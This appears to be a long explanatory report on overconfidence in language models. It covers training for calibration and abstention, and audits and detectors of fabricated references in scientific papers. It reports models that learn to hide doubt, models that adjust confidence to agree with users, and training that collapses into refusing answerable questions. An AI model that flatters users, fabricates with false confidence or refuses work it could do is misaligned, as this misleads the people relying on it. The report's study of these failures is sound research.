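Averages can also mislead. The model trained only for correctness stated a probability between 85% and 100% for almost every answer. It was right about 90% of the time on CommonsenseQA, so it looked well calibrated there, like the forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its own uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the other model's.

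### Training on ratings

Developers can use these rewards only when they know the right answer. For most requests to a chatbot they rely on people's ratings, usually through a reward model, which is a program that predicts those ratings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models favoured responses that stated high confidence, whatever their quality, and that training with them led language models to state more confidence. Reward models also come to depend on other surface features, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces to accidental patterns in the preference data. Its remedy is to add pairs of responses in which the one with the attractive feature is marked as worse.

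Even a small reward for confidence can make a model overstate its probability of being right. Suppose a developer adds 0.2 × q to the RLCR reward because raters like confident answers. The best strategy is then to state p + 0.1, so the model exaggerates every probability by ten percentage points, capped at 100%. Without the squared-error penalty, any reward for confidence would push the stated probability to 100%.

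According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training on instructions and ratings worsens their calibration even when it improves their accuracy. The paper also describes models that adjust their confidence to agree with the user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives another explanation from earlier research, "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates its probability on the kind of answer people prefer and neglects alternatives that could be right. The same paper cites evidence that, after such training, models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their text probabilities, which supports Wagner and Abend's preference for stated probabilities.

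*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds, without measurements, that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges, so models learn to produce what looks like knowledge. The studies of reward models support its claim about confidence, but ratings cannot be the whole cause, because training on correctness alone also produces overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training on mathematics, which involved no raters, raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its calibration error on competition problems grew from 0.31 to 0.36. A reward for correctness gives a model no incentive to report doubt, and a reward based on ratings may teach it to hide doubt.

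### How current models compare

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests whether models answer when they should not. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of one point. In the autumn of 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

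Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Together with its net score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Which model is best therefore depends on the penalty for wrong answers, as the table shows, assuming the models' answers would stay the same.

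| Model | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

An earlier Claude model showed the same pattern. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from the summer of 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall and 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know.

Scores have nevertheless risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, shortly before the questions changed, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

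The September results from Artificial Analysis also show why the rate of wrong answers is a poor measure by itself. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can achieve this by declining almost every question it can't answer. OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. For example, a model with no Māori can decline every question in the language, while a model with some has to estimate whether each answer is right. The benchmark tests calibration only indirectly, because it records whether a model answers, not the probability it would state.

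### Training models to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention directly, for example with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The right behaviour earns the most reward on average, but several 2026 studies found that training often fails to produce it.

*KARL* (2026) describes one reason. In a common training method, the model responds to each question several times, and the developer reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Early in training, the model may give only wrong answers and abstentions to a hard question. Abstaining then always beats the average, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to solve the problem, and may never recover.

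*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the collapse in a maze, where a small program could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. The program soon retreated every time if the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, and it stopped retreating if the reward was 0.1. A program that almost always retreats makes too few attempts at the goal to learn from them.

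Their remedy is to maximize a different quantity. If c is the reward for abstaining, their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains to try. Arora and colleagues trained small language models on mathematics with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses, much like an open rubric. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. At a given error rate, GracefulRL also produced more right answers than RLCR with a confidence threshold.

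This is a large improvement, but the published figures imply that at most two thirds of the answers the cautious model still gave were right. The model still guessed too often by the standard of its reward, which was 0.8 for abstaining and so made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which concerns models that search for information, gives a model a larger reward for refusing to answer a question when the model's estimated chance of being right is lower. It reduces this reward if the model begins to refuse too often. These methods may not suit every model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that earlier successes do not settle whether training, prompting or selecting among answers will work best for a particular model and budget.

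### What the reward should measure

Neither RLCR nor a penalty for errors rewards a model for its explanation. This matters because Cai and colleagues found that model judges accept more wrong answers when an explanation comes with them. A developer who used such a judge to assign rewards would teach the model to write convincing explanations, whether or not they support the right answer. When the right answer is known, it is safer to score only whether the model's final answer matches it.

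Models should still be allowed to reason. RLCR's instructions ask the model for specific doubts and for other approaches that could lead to a different answer, and this analysis improved calibration somewhat. Asking what might be wrong also counteracts the neglect of alternatives that Koehler described.

A model should also keep some probability for "none of these". Damani and colleagues asked the same question several times and added up the average confidence the model gave to each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. For example, confidences of 60% and 30% in two answers leave 10% for an answer the model has not produced. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%, and on new subjects they were often higher, which leaves no room for a missing answer. Even a total of 100% is too high if the list may be incomplete, which is the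 concern behind van Fraassen's bad-lot objection. Training could include questions whose correct option is missing, with "none of these" as the right answer, as long as enough ordinary questions remain to keep the model from choosing it by default.

Developers can test whether arguing for an answer makes a model more confident in it. They can ask for its confidence in an answer, have it write a justification, and ask again. If average confidence rises while the answers stay the same, the model is treating its own argument as new evidence. A justification should change confidence only when it uncovers new evidence, such as a failed calculation or a source that disagrees.

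### Errors that training may not reach

A reward can lower a model's confidence in its errors only if the model can learn to tell them from its correct answers. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers in which a model had more confidence than its average for correct answers. When confidence was measured by text probability, these answers made up 21% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's errors on trivia questions. They made up 23% of the errors of a model ten times as large, which made far fewer errors overall.

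Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, since one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95% should be wrong. But the confident errors observed in these models were also unusually hard to correct. Models withdrew them less often than other errors when told to refuse questions they could not answer, more of them remained after training to refuse, and models tended to repeat them when asked to reconsider. In experiments with artificial data, such errors became more common when the training text contained more falsehoods and when the falsehoods were consistent with each other. Looking up outside sources and having several models debate seemed more promising. The models are old, but a widely repeated misconception could mislead a newer one in the same way.

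Many questions also have no answer that a developer can check. Damani and colleagues mostly used short answers that a program could compare with a reference, and Tan and colleagues assume that every answer is either completely right or wrong. But an essay may be partly right, and nobody yet knows whether a new scientific hypothesis is true. For such responses, developers must rely on ratings or hope that honesty learned on checkable questions carries over. In the RLCR experiments, it carried over only partly.

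A perfectly calibrated model can still fabricate. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time, which gives it a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but always states 0% never fabricates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error. RLCR also slightly favours guessing. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a guess with a stated confidence of 1/365 has an expected reward of about 0.000008, while a response that is certain to count as wrong receives at most zero. A reader who sees the date next to "0.3%" will know not to rely on it. If the chatbot shows only the date, the reader receives an ordinary fabrication, so the developer also has to set a confidence threshold below which the system gives no date.

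## Non-existent papers in scientific reference lists

A chatbot can say that a guessed birthday has a 0.3% chance of being right, but a reference list has no place for such a warning. If an author pastes a language model's suggested sources into a manuscript, an invented paper looks just like the real ones around it. References are also easier to check than most statements, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't, so researchers can use them to measure how many fabrications get past the people who rely on language models.

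### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. They came from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

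The researchers looked for references whose titles belong to no existing work. They worked in four steps:

1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
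3. They corrected titles that their software had extracted badly and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real, because databases have gaps and odd formatting can make the software miss a match. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label individual references as fabricated. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they took that level as the rate of ordinary matching failures. They counted only the excess as fabrication.

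Suppose 1% of references were unmatched before language models and 1.4% are now (the figures are invented). Out of a million references, 14,000 are now unmatched, and 10,000 of those would have been unmatched anyway. That leaves an estimated 4,000 fabrications, but nobody can tell which references they are. Any one unmatched reference has about a 29% chance (4,000/14,000) of being fabricated. Zhao and colleagues used probabilities of this kind to study who cites non-existent papers.

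| Archive | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in share of papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in share of papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.02 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

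The four archives gained an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The data stop in August, so the estimate relies on the trends having continued to the end of the year, and it is much less exact than six digits suggest. It is probably too low in one respect, because the fourth step treats an invented paper as real once several authors have cited it.

The method assumes that ordinary failures would have stayed at the same level without language models. That could be wrong if, for example, authors began citing more works that the databases do not cover. But estimated fabrication was higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern appeared across individual papers. Gaps in the databases would not obviously produce that pattern.

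The steepest rise in non-existent references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may be responsible. But Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, reports that tools almost never invent references if they retrieve real papers and verify citations with code. The rise may be due more to authors who let ordinary chatbots draft whole passages, including the references.

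*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found lower rates. In 2023, 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference, and in early 2026, 1 in 277 did (about 0.4%). In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of such papers rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. The true level is uncertain because an estimate based on excess can include other kinds of error, while a count of identified cases misses any that nobody recognized. Both audits show a steep rise.

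### A few in each paper

The last two columns of the table show that the number of papers with a small share of unmatched references grew much faster than the number in which at least half were unmatched. The problem therefore does not come mainly from a few authors who let a model invent their whole reference list. Zhao and colleagues think that models suggest a mixture of real and invented papers, and that authors accept some suggestions without looking them up.

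In experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented 20% to 91% of the references they gave. If a model invented 20% of its references and authors checked none of them, arXiv's 0.39% rate of non-existent references would mean that only about 2% of arXiv references came from such a model. Either few authors use a model's references without checking them, or the models they use invent a far smaller share than those in the experiments.

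Authors who cited non-existent papers tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. On SSRN, they had published 73% fewer. By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed, so these authors had become much more productive. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team. An inexperienced author working alone is less likely to notice that a paper in their field does not exist.

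Moderators and reviewers miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that their rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times that of accepted manuscripts. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Reviewers may not have caught all of the other 14.7%, since authors often cut references for other reasons when they revise a paper.

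Publication in a good journal is only a weak safeguard against non-existent references. In PubMed Central, the rate of such references was clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but among the rest it did not fall steadily as impact rose.

A fabricated reference can also start to look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries match no actual publication. A later author who searches for the title will find the entry. The papers that cite the fabricated work may also become training text for new models. The invented title would then appear several times in that text, as a well-established fact does.

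### What makes an invented reference convincing

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Some of the fabricated references they found should have been obvious to anyone. Two listed the author as "Firstname Lastname", another listed "John Doe and Jane Smith", and several had identification numbers ending in "XXXX". Thirteen of the 100 published examples came from one paper on measuring the uncertainty of language models.

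The researchers work for GPTZero, which sells the program that flagged the references, so they have an interest in finding many. But a person checked each example, and anyone can look them up. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), about 1% of accepted papers were affected, and three to five experts had reviewed each affected paper.

Other examples are much better imitations. One credits Claudia Goldin with "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" and cites a 2014 issue of the *American Economic Review*, with volume and page numbers. Goldin is a Nobel laureate known for her work on women's pay, and the journal is one of the most respected in economics. But she wrote no article with that title, and the volume and page numbers belong to an unrelated article. Another reference credits two mathematicians with a paper on the Poisson equation. They have often published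 together on that subject, but not under that title.

Zhao and colleagues found the same preference for known names on a large scale. When names in fabricated arXiv references matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names. But names in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match any real researcher, so many of the names are invented too.

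Real references in the same papers also tended to be to work by prominent authors, which suggests that the models tend to produce names that appear often in their training text, whether or not the paper exists. Another possible reason is that newcomers to a field may cite its best-known figures even without using a model. The comparison matched papers by field, date and length of reference list, but not by the authors' experience.

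Neralla and colleagues compared each of the 100 NeurIPS references with the closest real paper they could find. The titles were often very similar, but the authors usually were not. Among the 47 references that their program rated as probably fabricated and whose authors it could read, 45 shared fewer than 30% of their authors' surnames with the closest paper. The titles are similar partly because the program chose the closest paper mainly by title, so the mismatch in authors is more informative. That mismatch is compatible with the preference for prominent names, since a model can attach famous people to a paper they did not write. For example, one reference gives the title of a paper on predicting which advertisements people click, but its authors, conference and year belong to a famous paper on training neural networks.

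Convincing references therefore combine a known name, a fitting title and a suitable journal. This makes them plausible, but only loosely lovely in Lipton's sense, because a reference points to evidence for a claim and usually explains nothing. If the article credited to Goldin existed, it would be a reason to believe a statement about pay, but its title, journal and page numbers would not help anyone understand why women earn less. The closest connection to loveliness is that these references fit with background knowledge, which is one explanatory virtue. Readers know that Goldin studies pay and that the journal publishes such work, so nothing in the reference seems out of place.

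Inference to the best explanation describes what readers do with a reference. They see a name, a title, a journal and page numbers, and the obvious explanation is that somebody copied them from a real paper. Until recently the other explanations were poor, because hardly anyone would bother to invent page numbers. A language model can produce such details without effort, so they are now only weak evidence that the paper exists. Most references are still real, even on SSRN, where about 98% are, but at that rate a list of 50 would contain about one fabrication on average.

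### Six details and one paper

Detail makes a reference look as though someone had consulted the source, but it also creates more ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives a first author, a second author, a title, a journal, a year and page numbers. If each of the six is right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all six are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.53

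Almost half of such references would contain at least one error, even though each detail would be right nine times out of ten. Van Fraassen's point about informative theories also applies here, because the full reference cannot be more probable than any part of it.

In practice the details are not independent. If a model gets every detail right for 90% of papers and every detail wrong for the rest, each detail is still right 90% of the time, and so is the whole reference. If the errors never coincide, the whole reference is right only 40% of the time, because each of the six details is wrong in a different 10% of references. The NeurIPS examples lie between these extremes. Some are wrong throughout, while others combine a real title with invented authors.

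A reference with an error can still be to a real paper. Shmatko and colleagues distinguish flawed references, which have errors such as a misspelling or a missing author, from fabricated ones, which have errors people seldom make, such as a paraphrased title or a first name guessed from an initial. It can be difficult to judge how an error arose. In one case, researchers replied that a reference in their NeurIPS paper was a mistake and supplied the correct one, which had the same first author but a different title, year and identification number.

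Extra details do help a reader who checks them. One of the NeurIPS references cites volume 14 of a journal that has no such volume. A vague reference to "work by Goldin on pay" would be much more likely to be true, but much harder to disprove.

### Why models invent papers

The singleton theorem does not easily explain these errors, since Kalai and colleagues expect most publications to appear more than once in the training text. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so frequent fabrication does not contradict it but must have some other cause.

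Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent this information badly. Their example of a poor representation is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose the model has to finish two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, whose openings both end in "out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give each ending the same probability after either opening. If the openings are equally common and the model has to choose one of the two endings, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it is trained on.

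The general result covers questions with one right answer among at least C options. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any model of the given kind could achieve when it uses its text probabilities to sort right answers from wrong ones. The error rate in writing answers then satisfies

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is one half, so err is at least one half.

A modern language model processes the whole sentence and has no trouble with this example. Its difficulty with references may come from how it stores information. A database keeps each paper's title, authors and journal together in one record. A neural network stores what it has learned about millions of papers in the same set of numbers, and may retain that Goldin writes about pay without retaining the title of any particular article. Kalai and colleagues observe that a network is less reliable here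 than a database compiled from the same training text. They offer this as a possible cause but did not test it on references. It fits well with Guo and Li's proof that a model with too little memory will give some false statements the same confidence as true ones.

The expectation that there are few singletons is also untested. Famous papers appear thousands of times, but an obscure one may be mentioned only a few times, and some of those mentions will omit its volume and page numbers. The singleton rate could be higher for complete references than for titles.

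An author may write a sentence and then ask a model for a paper that supports it, when nobody has published one. The model should respond that it has no such paper to cite, but it can easily generate a title that fits.

### When a familiar name prevents an "I don't know"

A poor representation could explain why a model fails to produce the right title, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a possible reason in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features changed the probability of the model's next word.

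They first asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which apologized and did not answer. A group of features connected with being unable to answer was active, apparently by default whenever a user asked something. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the default, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

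The researchers next asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper. The features for familiar names were weakly active for Karpathy and held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently recognized Karpathy's name but had not learned which papers he wrote.

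This is good evidence for the mechanism in that example, because changing the features changed the answer. It is weaker evidence about reference lists in general, because the paper the model named is real. The experiment explains why the model answered but doesn't show how it comes to invent a title. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and switching on the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

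Another research group found something similar in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They identified directions in the network's activity that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or thing. By pushing the activity along these directions, they could make the model refuse questions about things it recognized, or invent facts about things it didn't. The directions were found in the pretrained model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training reused an existing signal of familiarity. The experiments were in English and tested invented facts about people and things in general, not whole reference lists.

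If larger models work the same way, fabricated references should be common where a name or topic is familiar but the details are not. This would help explain why so many real names in fabricated references belong to prominent researchers. A familiar name makes the model more likely to answer and the reader more likely to believe the answer. The many references with invented names need another explanation. Perhaps the topic was familiar even though no author was, but nobody has shown this.

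### Penalties for authors

Research institutions have mostly responded by holding authors responsible. For its 2025 papers, NeurIPS allowed authors to use any suitable tool, including language models. According to Shmatko and colleagues, its policy also made fabricated references grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

During the final checks before its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. A program flagged suspicious references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the works did not exist. The chairs then rejected the papers, although some authors had probably made travel plans. The association's executive later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

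The ACL's rule applies whether a person or a language model invented the reference, so the chairs had to establish only that the work did not exist. ArXiv's rule also requires a judgement about the authors. In May 2026, 404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich of arXiv had announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output. His examples of such evidence were fabricated references and comments that the model had left in the text, such as an offer to make further changes. He explained that in these cases "we can't trust anything in the paper".

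That reason is an inference to the best explanation. Carelessness about model output would explain a fabricated reference and make other errors likely. The inference is strong when the cited author's name is "Firstname Lastname", but weaker when the only evidence is a title that nobody can find, since Zhao and colleagues' baseline shows that some references were untraceable before language models existed. Even a careless author may have reported sound experiments, so a fabricated reference is a better reason to examine a paper closely than to conclude that its results are false.

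Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the procedure to CERN Courier (2026). A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. After the one-year suspension, an author can ask for reinstatement, but in some cases their next papers, typically three, must pass peer review before they can be submitted. ArXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added their names without permission. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted it.

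Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity specialists support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. The audit's estimate of 3,353 fabricated references on arXiv in August 2025 alone, mostly a few per paper, supports their doubt. If arXiv catches only a small fraction of them, a severe penalty may deter authors less than a mild one that is almost always applied. ArXiv now also limits each author to two new submissions a month, which gives moderators less to examine and restricts the authors whose output has grown fastest.

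Courts have punished the same carelessness for longer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented and for standing by them after the court questioned them. Zhao and colleagues mention recent cases of fabricated material in court filings, and Neralla and colleagues cite research that found invented cases even in the output of commercial legal tools advertised as free of hallucination. Courts have an advantage over journals in catching fabrications, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each case, while reviewers of a scientific paper seldom have a similar reason to look up its references.

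## Checking whether a citation is real

Reviewers seldom look up references, so several groups have built programs to do it for them. The programs check whether the cited work exists, whether its title, authors and other details are right, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes an invented reference in a survey paper on language models. The survey credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a long paper at NAACL 2024, a conference on language technology, titled "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming Code-mixing Dilemmas in Multilingual Spoken Language Understanding". No such paper exists. There is a real NAACL 2024 paper called ContrastiveMix, but it is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang. In the reference, the method's name and the conference are correct, but the authors and most of the title are wrong. The real paper is about searching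 for documents across languages, so it is unlikely to support a claim about understanding speech. İlter calls such references chimeric because they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist.

### Judging a reference by its look

The check that takes the least effort uses only the text of the reference. To develop such a check for *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models without web search, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked for each reference in three databases and scored the closest match from 0 to 100 by title, authors and year. Naser counted a reference as fabricated if its score was below 80, and also tried a threshold of 65.

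| Model | References given | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
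| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The last column is probably closer to the true rate of non-existent papers. Another model searched the web for 75 references with scores from 65 to 79 and found that 71 were real. It found 8 real works among 75 references with lower scores.

The failure rate also depended on the prompt. With the stricter threshold, 74.1% of references failed when Naser asked for recent work and 55.0% when he asked for the most important papers on a topic. Every model did worse on recent work, which appears less often in training text. These rates are higher than most in the table because the table's totals also include prompts in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list. A model that recalled few papers and picked many from the lists would therefore get a low overall rate. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave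 the fewest references, so this may partly explain their lead.

The models Naser tested gave no references in 3,030 responses to prompts that told them not to cite papers. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only because users ask for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

Naser then trained a classifier on 27 features of the text, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.876, which is the chance that it rates a random fabricated reference as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. On references from a model left out of its training, its AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini.

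The fabricated references had slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), and only 5% used "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. No single feature had an AUC above 0.62. The classifier was also trained on Naser's stricter labels, so many of its "fabricated" examples were real papers with inexact details. A text-only check is fast enough to decide which references to look up first, but it can't establish whether a reference is real. The ContrastiveMix reference has no "et al.", for example, but neither do most real ones. A model could also learn to add "et al." to every invented reference, and then "et al." would no longer be evidence that a reference is real.

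### Asking the model who wrote the paper

In 2023, models usually had no search tool, and researchers tried to detect fabrications by questioning the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched the web for each exact title and classed 46.8% of GPT-4's 1,000 titles as invented.

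The researchers then asked the model in three separate conversations who wrote each work, and measured how closely the three lists agreed. A model that has retained a real paper should name the same authors each time, while invented authors are likely to vary. The method had an AUC of 0.878 with GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the work existed did about as well (0.887 for the best wording), but asking about authors worked better with two weaker models.

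This method fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors in all three conversations. They did write a book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also flags some real citations as fake, because a model may recognize a title without having retained the authors.

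Naser tested a simpler version of the idea, repeating the request and keeping only the papers that came up again. Of the papers a model gave in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Of the titles three or more models gave, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those from a single model. These figures may overstate how well the method works if they include the prompts with supplied lists, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree. Keeping only repeated papers also favours famous work over obscure but relevant work.

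Agrawal and colleagues noted that looking references up in a publication index would be more accurate than questioning the model. Most checkers now look references up, and they use language models mainly to read each reference and compare it with the search results.

### Looking the reference up

CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe, is one of the most thorough of these checkers. It works in four steps:

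1. It reads the reference list. Text-recognition software finds each entry on the page, and a language model compares the recognized text with an image of the entry and separates it into title, authors, venue, year and other details.
2. It gathers evidence, starting with the cheapest source. It looks in its own store of verified references, follows any link in the entry, queries eight publication databases, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports the reference.
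3. It compares each detail with the records it has found. Fixed rules deal with differences in punctuation, capital letters and common abbreviations. If they don't settle the matter, a language model decides whether the remaining differences are harmless.
4. It sends unresolved cases to one of three language-model judges, which specialize in valid, uncertain and fabricated references.

The verdict is "real", "potential" or "hallucinated". "Potential" covers cases that nobody could settle from the records, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", or a volume number that no database lists. When the researchers replaced the three judges with a single general one, the score for recognizing such cases fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

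Li and colleagues made 2,450 test references from real ones. Some were correct, some were uncertain, and the rest had one detail changed, such as the year. CiteTracer classified 97.6% of them correctly, and 96.1% when it read them from a PDF. It accepted only 2 of the 1,156 references with a false detail. The researchers also collected 957 fabricated references that the organizers of two conferences had found in submitted papers. CiteTracer labeled 929 of these (97.1%) "hallucinated" and the other 28 "potential", accepting none as real.

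The second set contained no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags them. In the first set, CiteTracer labelled 34 of 1,023 correct references hallucinated (3.3%), and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it read them from a PDF. "Hallucinated" is also a strong word for what CiteTracer detects, since a real paper cited with the wrong year gets the same label as a paper that does not exist. Li and colleagues say that a person should check each flag, and that an error in a reference is not evidence of misconduct.

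Simpler checkers combine everything into one score. The program that Neralla and colleagues tested uses

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

where each match is a number from 0 to 100. A score below 60 means "likely hallucinated" and a score of 80 or more means "verified". A real title with invented authors and the wrong journal therefore scores exactly 60, which counts only as a partial match. If the program cannot read the authors or the journal, it uses the title match in their place, so a copied title alone can score 100. On the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references described earlier, the program called 66 likely hallucinated and 28 partial matches, and verified 6.

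Checking only whether an identifier leads to a real paper is riskier still. Two of the chimeric references that İlter found have the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they distort. One cites the well-known paper Self-Refine under invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who follows its identifier will reach a real paper on the right subject, and has to compare the authors to notice the problem.

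### The right paper with the wrong details

Many references are to real papers but contain errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, studied entries in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and usually only the first author of each of 931 real papers, and asked for the full entry. All three models could search the web.

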